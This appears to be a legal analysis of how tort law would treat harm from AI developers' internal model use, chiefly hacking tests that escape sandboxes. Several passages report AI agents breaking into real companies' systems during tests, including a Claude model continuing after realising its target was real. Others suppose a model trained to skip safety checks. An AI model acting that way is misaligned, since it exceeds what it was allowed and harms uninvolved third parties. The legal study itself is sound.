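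The stronger reason to expect English judges not to create new strict liability is that they have said they don't want to. Lord Goff wrote in *Cambridge Water* that Parliament should normally decide which high-risk operations carry strict liability, since a statute can identify the activities precisely and people then know whether it applies to them. Lord Bingham quoted this with approval nine years later, when he declined to extend the rule.

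In *A Thing Less Likely to Do Mischief*, Chan-Wei proposes a compromise in which English courts would keep the rule but use a separate test for "ultra-hazardous" activities. These would be defined much as in the Second Restatement, but with more attention to what is customary in the locality, and claimants would have to prove less fault than negligence requires. A hacking test would have a reasonable chance of meeting the definition. Critics such as Peter Cane reply that people judge whether a risk is acceptable by how much they value the activity, so the "ultra-hazardous" label can't be applied neutrally. This objection clearly applies to AI, because people disagree sharply about its value.

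### Law without an escape requirement

American courts also started from *Rylands*, and the Restatement factors on place and common usage still reflect it. But American strict liability does not require anything to cross a boundary, so whether weights or commands escaped would be irrelevant in California.

India went further in *M.C. Mehta v Union of India* (1987), a case about a gas leak at a chemical plant in Delhi. The Supreme Court held that an enterprise carrying on a hazardous or inherently dangerous activity must compensate everyone harmed by an accident in it. The court referred to danger to people working in the factory as well as those living nearby, so an escape is unnecessary. None of the *Rylands* defenses applies, so the enterprise would be liable even if a saboteur caused the accident. The court also said that larger and richer enterprises should pay more, so that the award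 deters them. IndiaCorpLaw, a legal blog, describes this as a move to "absolute liability".

Indian judges later disagreed about whether the principle was binding, though the Supreme Court relied on it again in 1996. The principle would suit an accident in an AI-run chemistry laboratory, but it fits a data breach less naturally because the court was concerned with threats to health and safety. Extending it to hacking would mean treating software as inherently dangerous, like poisonous gas, and a judge might reasonably refuse to do so.

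Australia abandoned the rule in *Burnie Port Authority v General Jones* (1994), where a contractor's welding set fire to insulation in a cold store and destroyed a company's frozen vegetables. Most of the judges in the High Court, Australia's highest court, held that negligence had absorbed *Rylands*. They said it was unclear what counted as a "dangerous substance" or a "non-natural use", and that most people who could win under the old rule would win in negligence anyway.

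The port authority still lost. The judges held that someone who brings a dangerous substance onto premises, or lets others do dangerous work there, owes a duty of care that can't be passed on to a contractor. They adopted an earlier judge's remark that the necessary care may be "so stringent as to amount practically to a guarantee of safety". A developer that relied on an outside firm to seal off a hacking test would be liable for that firm's carelessness. It would escape liability only if everyone involved had taken care, and the standard of care would be very high for a test this dangerous.

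The Australian approach handles networked software better than the English rule. It doesn't require land or an escape, and the court considers directly whether the precautions matched the danger. Its weakness, which Lord Walker identified, is that the claimant must still prove that somebody was careless.

### Harm inside the developer's premises and outside them

The table compares four accidents. It assumes that the claimant isn't the developer's employee, since separate rules on workplace injuries may apply to employees.

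| Who is harmed | England | United States | India | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An outside inspector, hurt by a robot in the developer's laboratory | No strict liability | Possible, unless she accepted the risk | Likely if the work is hazardous | Negligence, perhaps with the stricter duty |
| A neighbor, when fumes from the laboratory drift next door | Possible for damage to land but not for injury | Possible for both | Likely for both | Negligence, perhaps with the stricter duty |
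| Another company whose equipment is in the same data center | Depends on who occupies which part | Possible if there is physical damage | Doubtful unless people are in danger | Negligence |
| A company elsewhere, after a break-in through the internet | Doubtful | Possible, but the lack of physical harm is an obstacle | Doubtful | Negligence, though the stricter duty is uncertain |

Researchers from METR and government institutes already work on developers' premises, and some may one day stand beside equipment controlled by an unreleased model. Their position would resemble that of Mrs Read, the inspector injured by an explosion inside a munitions factory in *Read v Lyons*. If a robotic arm hurt one of them, she would have no strict liability claim in English law, however dangerous the experiment, because the danger would not have escaped the developer's premises. The same would be true if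 it damaged her laptop. Lord Scott said in *Transco* that Mrs Read would also have needed to prove negligence if her car had been damaged in the factory's car park.

If the same experiment released a corrosive gas into the building next door, there would be an escape. The neighbor could then claim in England for damage to the building, but not for injury to their lungs, because the rule is treated as protecting land. Most people would choose to compensate the injury rather than the damage to the building.

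The escape requirement is harder to apply when companies share a building. Suppose a model overrode a data center's cooling controls and ruined another company's machines. If the two companies occupied separate units, as the businesses in Hereford did, the damage would have crossed a boundary. But if the developer occupied the whole building and the other company only kept a rack there, Lord Scott's car park reasoning would defeat the claim. He thought even the gas company in *Transco* had this problem, because the water had never left the council's land.

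A contractor that runs part of the test is in a weaker position than either of them. If Claude had wrecked Irregular's simulated network, the damage might have crossed from one company's control to another's. But unlike the real companies that Claude broke into, Irregular had agreed, for a fee, to have a hacking model on its network. Lord Hobhouse treated consent and mutual benefit as a defense under the rule, so Irregular would probably have to rely on its contract or prove negligence.

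## Which losses from internal use a court could compensate

A claimant who shows that a test was abnormally dangerous, or that something escaped from it, can still recover only for certain kinds of loss. Strict liability mainly covers bodily injury and damage to physical property, and an AI agent that breaks into a computer often causes neither.

### One accident and its losses

Suppose a developer is testing an unreleased model's hacking skills. An agent gets onto the internet through a flaw in the package server and breaks into a company that makes sterile fluids for hospitals and runs the software that monitors their oxygen tanks. The agent shuts down both the fluid production and the monitoring software.

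At one hospital, the oxygen pressure drops without setting off an alarm, and a patient suffers brain damage. At the supplier's factory, two sterilizing machines overheat and can't be repaired. The agent copies the supplier's personnel files and deletes its order database. The supplier loses two weeks of sales, partly because the machines are ruined and partly because it can't take orders. Several hospitals run short of fluids and postpone operations. Before leaving the developer's network, the agent had also taken control of a robotic arm in the developer's laboratory, and the arm broke a visiting evaluator's wrist.

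The table assumes that an American court has classed the test as abnormally dangerous and that an English court treats commands sent over a network as an escape. Both assumptions are generous to the claimants.

| Loss | Amount | American strict liability | Rule in Rylands v Fletcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's brain damage | $3 million | Yes | No |
| Two sterilizing machines | $1.2 million | Yes | Probably |
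| Profit lost because the machines failed | $500,000 | Yes | Probably |
| Profit lost because the supplier couldn't take orders | $1.5 million | Probably not | Arguable |
| Copied personnel files (investigation and warnings to staff) | $400,000 | No | No |
| Deleted order database | $300,000 | Probably not | Probably not |
| Hospitals' postponed operations | $600,000 | No | No |
| Evaluator's broken wrist | $100,000 | Doubtful | No |

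The losses add up to $7.6 million. American strict liability would probably reach $4.7 million of this, and the English rule $1.7 million.

### Injured people and broken machines

Section 20 of the Third Restatement, as reproduced in Lewis & Clark Law School's class notes *Strict Liability*, makes anyone who carries on an abnormally dangerous activity strictly liable for "physical harm". The Restatement defines physical harm as impairment of the human body, land or tangible belongings. The Second Restatement similarly covers harm to "the person, land or chattels" (movable belongings). The harm to the patient and the ruined machines qualifies under both.

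Software can physically damage a machine. The Stuxnet worm, which security researchers discovered in 2010, wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant by changing the speed at which they spun. A court would therefore readily treat the harm to the sterilizing machines as physical damage, even though a command caused it.

Under section 519(2) of the Second Restatement, strict liability covers physical harm only if it is the kind of harm that makes the activity abnormally dangerous. In *Foster v. Preston Mill Co* (1954), a company blasting for a logging road frightened the mink on a farm more than two miles away, and the mothers killed their young. The Supreme Court of Washington refused to hold the company strictly liable because the deaths resulted from the unusual nervousness of mink, rather than from the flying rock or violent vibration that people fear from blasting.

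The same argument would be weaker against the patient. People fear hacking largely because computers control things like oxygen tanks, so the patient's injury is close to the center of the risk, even though the developer could say it was only testing whether a model could exploit software flaws. A delivery driver who crashed while rushing to make up for the outage, however, would need to prove negligence, because that is a traffic accident.

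Suppose the hospital was also careless because a nurse didn't read a pressure gauge. Under section 522 of the Second Restatement, a defendant stays strictly liable even when someone else's careless act, however unexpected, helps cause the harm. The patient could still claim from the developer, which might then recover part of the money from the hospital.

In England the patient would have no claim, because *Rylands* protects only rights in land. The supplier has a better case because it occupies its factory, and a machine bolted to the floor may count in law as part of the land. A claim for loose equipment is harder, but Lord Hoffmann said in *Hunter v Canary Wharf* (1997), a nuisance case, that someone whose land floods may also recover for belongings the flood destroys and for profits lost because the land was unusable. A judge would first have to find that the agent's commands damaged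 the factory itself, as water damages a field.

The English rule in *Rylands v Fletcher* still works when the physical damage is obvious. In December 2005, explosions destroyed much of the Buncefield oil depot after someone overfilled a tank. According to *Colour Quest v Total Downstream*, a summary of the 2009 judgment by barristers at Maitland Chambers, the operator, Total, was liable under *Rylands* to claimants outside the site.

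### Copied and deleted data

Copying the personnel files left the supplier's own copies intact, so no property was damaged even if a court treats files as property. The $400,000 spent on finding out what happened and warning the staff is therefore a purely financial loss. Most of the known losses in 2026 were also purely financial.

Deletion is closer to physical damage, because the supplier loses something it had. American judges have considered whether lost data counts as physical damage mainly in disputes over insurance policies that cover "direct physical loss or damage", and they disagree. In *National Ink & Stitch v. State Auto* (2020), a printing business had lost its artwork to ransomware, malicious software that locks files until the owner pays, and its computers still worked but ran more slowly. A federal judge in Maryland ruled that the lost data and the impaired computers each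 counted as physical loss. In *EMOI Services v. Owners Insurance* (2022), the Supreme Court of Ohio ruled against a software company also hit by ransomware, reasoning that software has no physical existence and so can't suffer physical damage.

The Ohio reasoning is the better guide to strict liability because the Third Restatement's definition requires tangible property, while the Maryland policy expressly covered electronic data. An order database is not tangible in any ordinary sense, so a court could include it only by holding that the agent damaged the disk.

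English criminal courts once treated altering data on a disk as damage to the disk. In *R v Whiteley* (1991), the Court of Appeal upheld a hacker's conviction for criminal damage because he had rearranged the magnetic particles on a university's disks. By then, Parliament had already passed the Computer Misuse Act 1990, which provided that, in later cases, altering a computer's contents would not count as criminal damage unless it impaired the machine's physical condition. In *Your Response v Datateam* (2014), a civil case, the Court of Appeal held that a database cannot be physically possessed. The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 allows judges to recognize new kinds of digital property, but the Law Commission, which proposed it, had assets such as cryptocurrency in mind, not ordinary records. Even if a court treated data as property, *Rylands* would still require damage to land.

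Recovery therefore depends largely on whether the agent damages hardware, which the victim cannot control. If the agent had also overwritten the low-level software that starts the supplier's servers, and the supplier had to buy new machines, that would be damage to tangible property. A claimant can normally recover the financial losses that follow from physical damage, so the supplier could also claim the cost of rebuilding the database that was on the servers. An agent that deletes every file but leaves the hardware working may do more harm and expose its developer to less liability. Hugging Face rebuilt its compromised machines, and a court would want to know whether that meant replacing hardware or reinstalling software.

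Legislators can avoid this problem by listing the loss of data as a kind of damage. The European Union did so in its 2024 directive on defective products, but only for data that people don't use professionally, which would exclude the supplier's data.

### Lost business and two laboratory outbreaks

Pure economic loss is financial loss that doesn't follow from injury to the claimant's own person or property. The hospitals' $600,000 loss is an example, because the agent damaged none of their property, and the injury to a patient at one of them doesn't count as an injury to the hospital. Courts usually refuse to compensate pure economic loss, and English judges explained why in two cases about viruses that escaped from research laboratories.

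The facts of *Weller v Foot and Mouth Disease Research Institute* (1966) are unusually close to those of an AI experiment that goes wrong. The Institute was studying foot-and-mouth disease, a highly infectious disease of cattle, and the virus infected farms nearby. The government closed two cattle markets, and two firms of auctioneers sued for the profits they lost on six market days. The *Melbourne University Law Review*'s case notes (1966) explain that the judge assumed, for the purposes of the ruling, that the Institute had been negligent and could have foreseen the auctioneers' loss. He still decided against them because the Institute owed a duty to people whose cattle might catch the disease, and the auctioneers owned no cattle.

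In *Weller & Co. v. Foot and Mouth Disease Research Institute* (1965), Justice Widgery observed that if the auctioneers could claim, so could almost everyone else in a farming district, including truckers with no animals to move, dairies short of milk and sellers of cattle feed. The auctioneers' *Rylands* claim also failed, because they had no interest in any land the virus reached. The Lloyd's Law Reports summary describes this holding as restricting the *Rylands* rule to "proximate and direct consequences".

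The same thing happened in 2007 at Pirbright in Surrey, where the Institute for Animal Health studied the virus and a private company, Merial, made vaccines. Fourteen farmers sued, saying the virus had leaked through faulty drains. Seven had lost their herds because officials slaughter animals that are or may be infected. The other seven had healthy herds but couldn't move or export them under the emergency restrictions. They claimed for lost sales, lost milk, extra feed and animals that had grown too fat for the market.

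The High Court's *D Pride & Partners v Institute for Animal Health & Ors* (2009), a later judgment on legal costs, records that the laboratories paid the first group everything it had asked for, without admitting liability, even though they thought the figures inflated. Justice Tugendhat dismissed the second group's claims before trial, then ordered the farmers to pay £820,000 towards the defendants' legal costs, and nobody appealed. He described *Weller* as the obstacle the second group had to overcome, and said that if they had succeeded the damages would have run to many millions of pounds.

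The judge's reasoning matters for software because he was willing to extend the idea of physical damage. Old Square Chambers' *D Pride & Partners v. Institute for Animal Health* (2009), a summary by the chambers of the Institute's barristers, reports that he accepted that an animal kept too long on the farm might count as physically damaged. He rejected a category of losses "analogous to physical damage", which would best suit a claimant whose data had been deleted. Even the claims for animals kept too long failed, because the farmers' losses had come indirectly, through government restrictions that affected every livestock farmer in the country. He applied the same limits to nuisance and *Rylands*, so claimants could not avoid them by relabelling the claim.

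The hospitals in the invented accident are like the auctioneers, so their claims would fail. A rival supplier would also lose its claim if it had to shut down for a week because a regulator, alarmed by the attack, ordered all such companies to disconnect their systems. The supplier whose machines were ruined is like the farmers with infected herds, at least in its claims for the machines and for the $500,000 of profit it lost with them. If the developer behaved like the Pirbright laboratories, it would settle those claims quickly and fight the rest.

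The $1.5 million that the supplier lost because it couldn't take orders falls between these positions. The supplier was the agent's direct victim, so Widgery's worry about endless claims hardly applies. But American strict liability requires physical harm, and nothing physical broke, so the claim would probably fail there. An English judge might be slightly more receptive, because the supplier could argue that it lost the use of its factory for two weeks. The developer's agent would have caused that interference directly, whereas at Pirbright it came from government orders. The judge would still have to accept that disabling computers counts as interference with land.

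American courts also limit recovery for pure economic loss in negligence cases, but with more exceptions. In *People Express Airlines v. Consolidated Rail* (1985), a tank car leaked at a freight yard in Newark, and an airline had to leave its terminal for about 12 hours. The Supreme Court of New Jersey let the airline sue for its lost business because the railroad should have known that a leak would affect that airline in particular. California's highest court took a narrower view in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019). A gas well near Los Angeles had leaked for almost four months from October 2015, thousands of residents had moved out, and local businesses had lost their customers. The court held that the gas company had no duty to protect the businesses from purely economic losses.

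Ramakrishnan argues that negligence law should give AI developers a duty to avoid economic and emotional injury when a model behaves in a way closely analogous to serious human wrongdoing. Breaking into a company's computers is a crime when a person does it, so the supplier could claim for its files, its database and its lost orders. The hospitals would still have trouble, since the agent did nothing to them. The proposal is sensible for internal use because it separates the people whose systems an agent attacked from the much larger number who did business with them. Claimants would still have to prove carelessness.

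### Staff and visitors

If the robotic arm had hit one of the developer's engineers, the engineer normally couldn't sue the developer. American states have workers' compensation schemes, which pay an injured employee's medical bills and part of the lost wages regardless of fault. In exchange, the employee gives up the right to sue the employer in tort, with narrow exceptions, mostly for injuries the employer meant to cause. The engineer could still sue another company that had supplied a faulty arm.

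Strict liability adds little for the people who work closest to unreleased models, because workers' compensation already pays them without proof of fault. It pays less than a successful lawsuit could, since it doesn't cover pain and suffering. In England an employee can claim state benefits and also sue the employer for negligence, but *Rylands* doesn't cover injuries inside the laboratory.

Because the evaluator isn't the developer's employee, she could sue the developer as a visitor could, in addition to receiving benefits from her own employer's scheme. The developer might argue that it directed her daily work and so became a second employer, which would bring back the ban on suing. That argument gets stronger the longer an evaluator works inside a company and follows its instructions.

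Her bigger difficulty is section 24 of the Third Restatement, which denies strict liability protection to people who come near a dangerous activity "for the purpose of securing some benefit" from it. Older law barred claims by anyone who had assumed the risk. *Robust Rationales, Slender Doctrines* (2009), an article on the Third Restatement, explains that the Restatement replaced this bar with comparative fault, which reduces a careless claimant's damages, but calls the section 24 exclusion "a ghost of the assumption-of-risk doctrine". The classic example is a vet who treats a tiger. An evaluator who visits a laboratory to study a dangerous model looks very similar, since she came because of the danger. She could reply that the public benefits from her work, but she also gets a salary and a report to publish.

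Most states still follow the Second Restatement, and she has a better chance there. Under that version she loses only if she knowingly accepted the danger. She knew the model could hack, but she may not have known that the robotic arm was on a network it could reach. A developer that warned visitors about connected equipment would be in a much stronger position.

Section 519(2) also requires the evaluator to show that the agent moved the arm by breaking into its controls. If the arm hit someone because of a worn bearing, that is an ordinary workplace accident, even if a hacking test was running on the next floor.

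Section 24 contains a second exception, for a defendant who carries on a dangerous activity because the law requires it. If legislators made hacking tests compulsory, a developer could argue that strict liability no longer applied to those tests. The drafters would need to specify whether it should still apply.

In England, a contractor with its own unit on the developer's site has a stronger claim than the evaluator, because something can escape into the unit. The developer would argue that the contractor had consented to the experiment. The Buncefield judgment suggests that this defence works only if the developer wasn't negligent, since Total's negligence prevented it from relying on the consent of companies within the depot. The question of consent doesn't arise for the evaluator, who occupies no land and whose injury is personal.

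### Harm that surfaces after release

An internal model can also hurt people who never interact with it, by shaping what the developer sells. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. An employee of a frontier company said that he was using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand new environments for training future models. Companies also use models on a massive scale for filtering training data, grading solutions and safety training.

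Suppose an internal model builds a flawed training environment that rewards an agent for skipping a safety check when time is short. Developers train the successor model in that environment and thousands of others, then test and release it. A year later, a clinic uses the successor to set infusion pumps. On a busy night it skips a check, and a patient receives an overdose.

The patient can try to trace the injury back to the internal model, but would have to prove that the successor would have made the check if the bad environment had never existed. Other environments may have taught it the same habit. The most direct test would be to train the successor again without the bad environment, but that would be very expensive and might not settle the question, because training partly depends on chance. Toner and colleagues expect the evidence to get worse. They note that researchers already struggle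 to understand everything their models produce, and that more automation would leave fewer records that a person can read and less time to read them.

The developer's decision to release the successor doesn't break the chain of causation, because a defendant can't break it with its own later decisions. The clinic may have been careless in relying on the model, but carelessness by a customer is foreseeable, and courts rarely let it excuse the person who created the danger. A deliberate crime might break the chain. If a hacker had used the successor's bad habit to poison the patient, the developer would have a good argument that the hacker alone caused the death.

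In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), Alaska's highest court held the owners of stored explosives strictly liable for a blast that thieves had set off to hide their theft. It reasoned that explosives are dangerous partly because people may misuse them. The same reasoning could apply to a model that can hack, but probably not to one that adjusts infusion pumps.

The patient's harder problem is that strict liability applies to dangerous activities, and building training environments isn't one. An overdose also isn't the kind of harm that makes a hacking test dangerous. The English rule requires an escape, and there was none because the developer sold access to the successor and the clinic chose to buy it. The patient would do better to sue over the released product and use the internal records to show what the developer knew. The delay usually doesn't bar the claim, because time limits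 for suing generally run from the injury, or from when the claimant could have discovered it, and not from the original mistake.

The closest precedent involves a variety of rice that its developer never put on sale. From 1998 to 2001, a company that Bayer later bought ran field trials of the rice, which it had modified to survive a weedkiller. In August 2006 the US government announced that traces of it had turned up in the country's commercial long-grain rice. Nobody showed that it was unsafe, and the Department of Agriculture approved it that November. But Japan had stopped buying American long-grain rice, the European Union had demanded tests on shipments, and the price had fallen.

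Thousands of farmers sued, and a federal court in Missouri handled most of the cases together as *In re Genetically Modified Rice Litigation*. Bayer argued that the rule against recovering pure economic loss barred the claims. The judge let them continue because the experimental rice had contaminated the farmers' own property. In December 2009 the first jury found Bayer negligent and awarded two Missouri farms about $2 million. Bayer lost further trials, and in July 2011 it agreed to pay up to $750 million to settle.

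The rice cases show that a long chain of events does not always defeat a claim. The farmers won even though five years passed between the last trials and the announcement, foreign governments made the decisions that did most of the financial damage, and a federal investigation never worked out how the rice got into the seed supply. The farmers near Pirbright also lost money because of government restrictions, but their animals never caught the disease, whereas the rice farmers had a physical trace of the experiment in their fields.

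A claimant harmed by an AI model would lack that kind of trace. A genetic test could show that a grain carried Bayer's modification, so the farmers didn't need to know exactly how it got there. A bad habit in a released model doesn't show where it came from, and models from several companies may share it. Only the developer's own training records could connect it to a particular internal model. The rice cases were also based on negligence, so they don't show that experimental use carries strict liability, even when an experimental crop ends up in the food supply.

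Copied code would be easier to trace. If an internal model writes a flawed function and the developer ships it in a product, the code's change history will often show who or what wrote it. The claim would then be like one about any other faulty part, and it wouldn't matter whether a person or a model had made the mistake.

### Losses that no court can reach

Tort law compensates people for harm they have already suffered, so nobody could recover damages if an agent tried to break into the hospital supplier and failed. If two developers run the same reckless test, only the one whose agent happens to find a weak password will pay. Nobody would have a claim over the actions that Anthropic's monitoring blocks, even if some of them came close to causing a disaster. A threatened neighbor can sometimes ask a judge to stop a dangerous activity in advance, but outsiders usually don't know what a developer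 is testing.

A court could not fully compensate losses that exceed what a developer owns. If a company worth $500 billion causes $2 trillion of damage, its victims can recover at most a quarter of their losses. They would probably get much less, because a frontier developer's value lies largely in its models and reputation, and the accident may destroy both. Shareholders lose their investment but don't normally owe anything more.

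A court could not compensate losses from a catastrophe that left nobody able to sue. Toner and colleagues quote a warning by some leaders in the field that losing control of autonomous AI could lead to "the marginalization or extinction of humanity". They add that if a company secretly accelerated its research, as Stix and colleagues feared, there might be few visible effects until the resulting systems started operating outside the company. The workshop's participants disagreed widely about how likely such scenarios are, but most thought them possible.

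Weil's punitive-damages proposal is meant to address these cases while the courts still work, by adding a share of the uninsurable risk to the award for a smaller accident. Suppose a jury accepts that the same kind of testing will cause one catastrophe for every 1,000 accidents like the one at the hospital supplier, and that the catastrophe would do $1 trillion more damage than the developer could pay. The developer should then pay an extra $1 billion for each of the 1,000 accidents, which adds up to the damage that no court could collect after the catastrophe.

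Courts would first have to change the purpose of punitive damages. These normally punish malice or recklessness, so the judges in the New Jersey rocket case refused them. Weil wants courts to award them even when the developer meant no harm. In England the proposal would need a statute, because judges there can award punitive damages in only a few situations, such as when a defendant calculated that breaking the law would be profitable.

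The strongest objection in American law is constitutional. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards more than nine times the compensation would be lawful. One award in the rice litigation was within that range. An Arkansas jury gave a group of farmers about $6 million in compensation and $42 million in punitive damages, and the state's highest court upheld the award in 2011. At the hospital supplier, a $1 billion punitive award would be more than 200 times the $4.7 million in compensation available under strict liability. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court added that a jury may not punish a defendant directly for harming people who aren't in the case, which would include the victims of a future catastrophe.

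Weil's supporters could cite *TXO Production v. Alliance Resources* (1993), where the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more damage. But that scheme was dishonest and aimed at a particular victim. A developer whose agent escaped from a well-run test would have had no such scheme, so a judge would probably find the later cases more similar.

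Whether the objection matters depends on how likely such an accident is to lead to a catastrophe, which nobody can estimate reliably. If the chance is one in 100,000 instead of one in 1,000, the extra payment falls from $1 billion to $10 million, about twice the compensation, and the constitutional problem disappears. The developer would call experts who think the risk is lower, the claimant would call experts who think it is higher, and the jury would have no record of past catastrophes to check them against.

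## What the injured party would have to prove, and which other claims are open

Under strict liability, an injured party would not have to prove that the developer was careless, but would still have to prove that the developer's model caused the harm and that the law compensates that kind of loss. Several other claims are available for the same event, but most require either that the developer sold something or that a person meant to do wrong, and neither was true of the attack on Hugging Face.

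### Product liability

Product liability makes the maker or seller of a defective product pay for the injuries it causes, in some cases without proof of negligence. The American Law Institute's 1998 Restatement on the subject applies only to businesses that sell or otherwise distribute the product, so it does not cover a developer that keeps a model to itself.

Ramakrishnan illustrates the gap with an unreleased model that its developer uses as a sales agent. The model chats with people on online message boards and tries to sell them access to the developer's other chatbots. It agrees with one man's psychotic delusions about his brother, and the man attacks his brother. The brother can't claim under product liability, because the developer never sold or distributed the sales model, but he can sue in negligence. Ramakrishnan finds the same gap when an insider steals a model that the developer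 has stored carelessly, and when a developer gives a copy to an outside tester without checking who works there.

The same goes for the few agents at Hugging Face that ran a model already on sale, because the sale had nothing to do with the attack.

Courts could relax the requirement of a commercial sale, as they have before. In *Price v. Shell Oil* (1970), California's highest court extended strict product liability to companies that lease out goods, but a company that leases out a truck still supplies it to a customer for money. Ramakrishnan warns that dropping the requirement might also make a hobbyist liable for a free app built on somebody else's open model, because product liability covers everyone in the chain of distribution. Judges also disagree on whether software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida held that a chatbot was one,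 but even if every court agreed, internal use would still involve no sale.

European law is slightly more promising for injured parties. David Hart explains on the UK Human Rights Blog that Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 doesn't treat software as a product and protects only consumers. The EU's new product liability directive does cover software, including AI that a company places on the market or puts into service after 9 December 2026. "Puts into service" might include a developer's own use of a model that it never sells. The directive also protects only consumers, so Hugging Face couldn't use it, but a hospital patient hurt by an escaped agent might be able to.

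### Negligence

A claimant in negligence has to prove that the developer owed a duty of care, that it breached the duty, and that the breach caused a loss the law recognizes.

The duty of care is easy to establish when someone is hurt or loses physical property, whether or not the model has been released. Two years before the Hugging Face attack, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, imagined researchers who ask a new model to write a computer worm as a test of its abilities. The worm escapes the test environment through a flaw and damages millions of machines. They thought the company could plausibly be liable in negligence under existing law. Hugging Face would have more trouble establishing a duty because its loss was mostly financial.

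To prove a breach, the claimant has to show that a reasonably careful developer would have acted differently. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes an American case from 1932 about a tugboat without a working radio. Most tugs had none, but the court still found a breach because a radio cost little compared with the cargo that was lost. OpenAI is in a worse position than the tugboat's owner because it already had automated monitors and had not turned them on for the hacking tests.

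The inner workings of the model matter less than one might expect. Courts judge a carmaker by its policies, decisions and accident record, and Ramakrishnan thinks they can judge an AI developer the same way. He found no case in which a developer argued in its defense that a model's dangerous behavior was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers argue instead that they took reasonable precautions, since admitting they had released something they couldn't control would invite punitive damages.

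The claimant's main difficulty is getting evidence, because the developer has nearly all of it. For example, Hugging Face had no way to know that OpenAI decided on 27 June to let the test continue after a security alert. Outsiders know this only because OpenAI published it.

In an American lawsuit, the claimant must usually get past a motion to dismiss before the two sides have to exchange relevant documents. The claimant then needs experts who can explain the documents to a jury. Ramakrishnan points out that many independent evaluators used to work for the developers, may still own shares in them, and rely on them for access to models. For example, the outsiders who know most about the July attack investigated it on OpenAI's premises with OpenAI's computing credits.

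On causation, Weil argues that claimants will struggle to show that a particular precaution would have prevented the harm. OpenAI believes its current monitors would have raised the alarm before the breach. It could still argue that an alarm would have made no difference because its staff ignored the alert in June, though few lawyers would want to put that argument to a jury.

Judges often require less proof of causation when the defendant was clearly careless. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a prescription drug overdose case, a federal appeals court reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. Leaving monitors off during a hacking test makes an unnoticed break-in more likely, so this reasoning would help Hugging Face if it could establish a duty.

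English law is similar. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics chaired by the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, issued a legal statement on unintended harm caused by AI, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted it. The statement doesn't bind judges, but Whittaker notes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that courts have widely cited the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities.

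According to Enyo Law's *Liability in the age of AI*, the taskforce concluded that a developer or deployer is liable for harm that an AI system causes while acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Whether they were foreseeable depends on what the system can and can't do, how autonomous it is, and how closely someone supervised it or should have. A developer that uses its own model can't argue that a customer should have supervised it, as it could with a released model.

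All three factors count against OpenAI. It was testing the agents because they might be good at hacking, it let them work alone for days, and it wasn't monitoring their reasoning. But the taskforce was describing existing law, so an English company in Hugging Face's position would still face the usual bar on recovering purely financial losses.

### When the model's behavior is the evidence

In *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a man in the street. He couldn't say what had gone wrong in the warehouse. The English judges held that barrels don't normally fall out of windows unless someone has been careless, so the owner of the flour had to explain the accident. American product law has a similar rule for products that clearly malfunction.

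Ramakrishnan wants judges to extend the idea to negligence claims about AI. Under his malfunction doctrine, a claimant who shows that a model behaved in a clearly flawed way could take the case to a jury without other evidence of carelessness. The jury could then find for either side. He also mentions a stronger version, in which the judge would tell the jury to find for the claimant unless the developer proves it was careful.

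He suggests two ways to define a malfunction. A court could ask whether the model did something that would be a serious crime or an intentional tort if a person had done it, or whether it violated a clear safety expectation held by its user or by outsiders.

The choice of definition matters for the 2026 break-ins. A person who knowingly attacked Hugging Face, as OpenAI's agents did, would have committed a crime. A person who honestly believed the target was simulated, as Claude's instructions said, would probably not have committed one, at least until they realized the target was real. Claude Opus 4.7 realized this and continued, but Anthropic's research model stopped. A rule based on crimes might therefore cover one of Anthropic's victims and not another. The safety-expectation definition would cover all of them, because people expect an AI company's tests to stay out of their computers.

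Existing law may already make negligence much easier to prove when a developer uses its model internally. Courts traditionally inferred negligence, as in *Byrne*, when the defendant had exclusive control of the thing that caused the injury. Ramakrishnan thinks control is of little help with AI models, but is mostly writing about models that customers use. A developer testing its own model chooses the task, runs the model and keeps the records. When it also builds the sandbox, its control is about as complete as the flour dealer's control of his barrels in *Byrne*.

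The inference is weaker if the accident could easily happen without carelessness. OpenAI would point to the unknown flaw, and Hugging Face would point to the June takeover of the same server.

Hart describes a version of the malfunction rule in the EU's new product liability directive. Under the directive, a defendant facing a plausible claim must disclose relevant evidence. Judges can presume the claimant is right if the defendant refuses, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. The European Commission had proposed similar rules for all harm caused by AI, but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

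If courts adopted the malfunction doctrine, strict liability would add less than its supporters expect. It would still help injured parties, mainly because a developer could no longer win by persuading the jury that it had been careful. That would matter most after a well-run test, when the developer would have strong evidence of care.

### Treating the model as an employee

An employer is vicariously liable for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it hired and supervised them carefully. Some scholars would apply the same rule to AI systems. The comparison fits internal use better than release, because the developer gives the model its tasks. The rule could also allow recovery for financial losses from fraud or hacking that negligence law does not cover. Ramakrishnan considers this the rule's one significant advantage.

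He still rejects it because courts would have to decide whether the model behaved reasonably, and he sees no sensible standard for judging a general-purpose model, which has no obvious human counterpart. An employer is also not responsible for wrongs unrelated to the job. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face to pass OpenAI's test, so they were arguably acting within their assigned work, but an agent that began committing credit card fraud halfway through the test might not be.

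English law is clearer. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's conclusion that an AI system has no legal personality, so nobody can be vicariously liable for what it does. A developer is still liable for its human employees, including the engineers who decide whether a test should continue.

### Break-ins that nobody intended

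Hugging Face suffered a computer intrusion, and the law has remedies for that. They are mostly remedies against people who break in on purpose.

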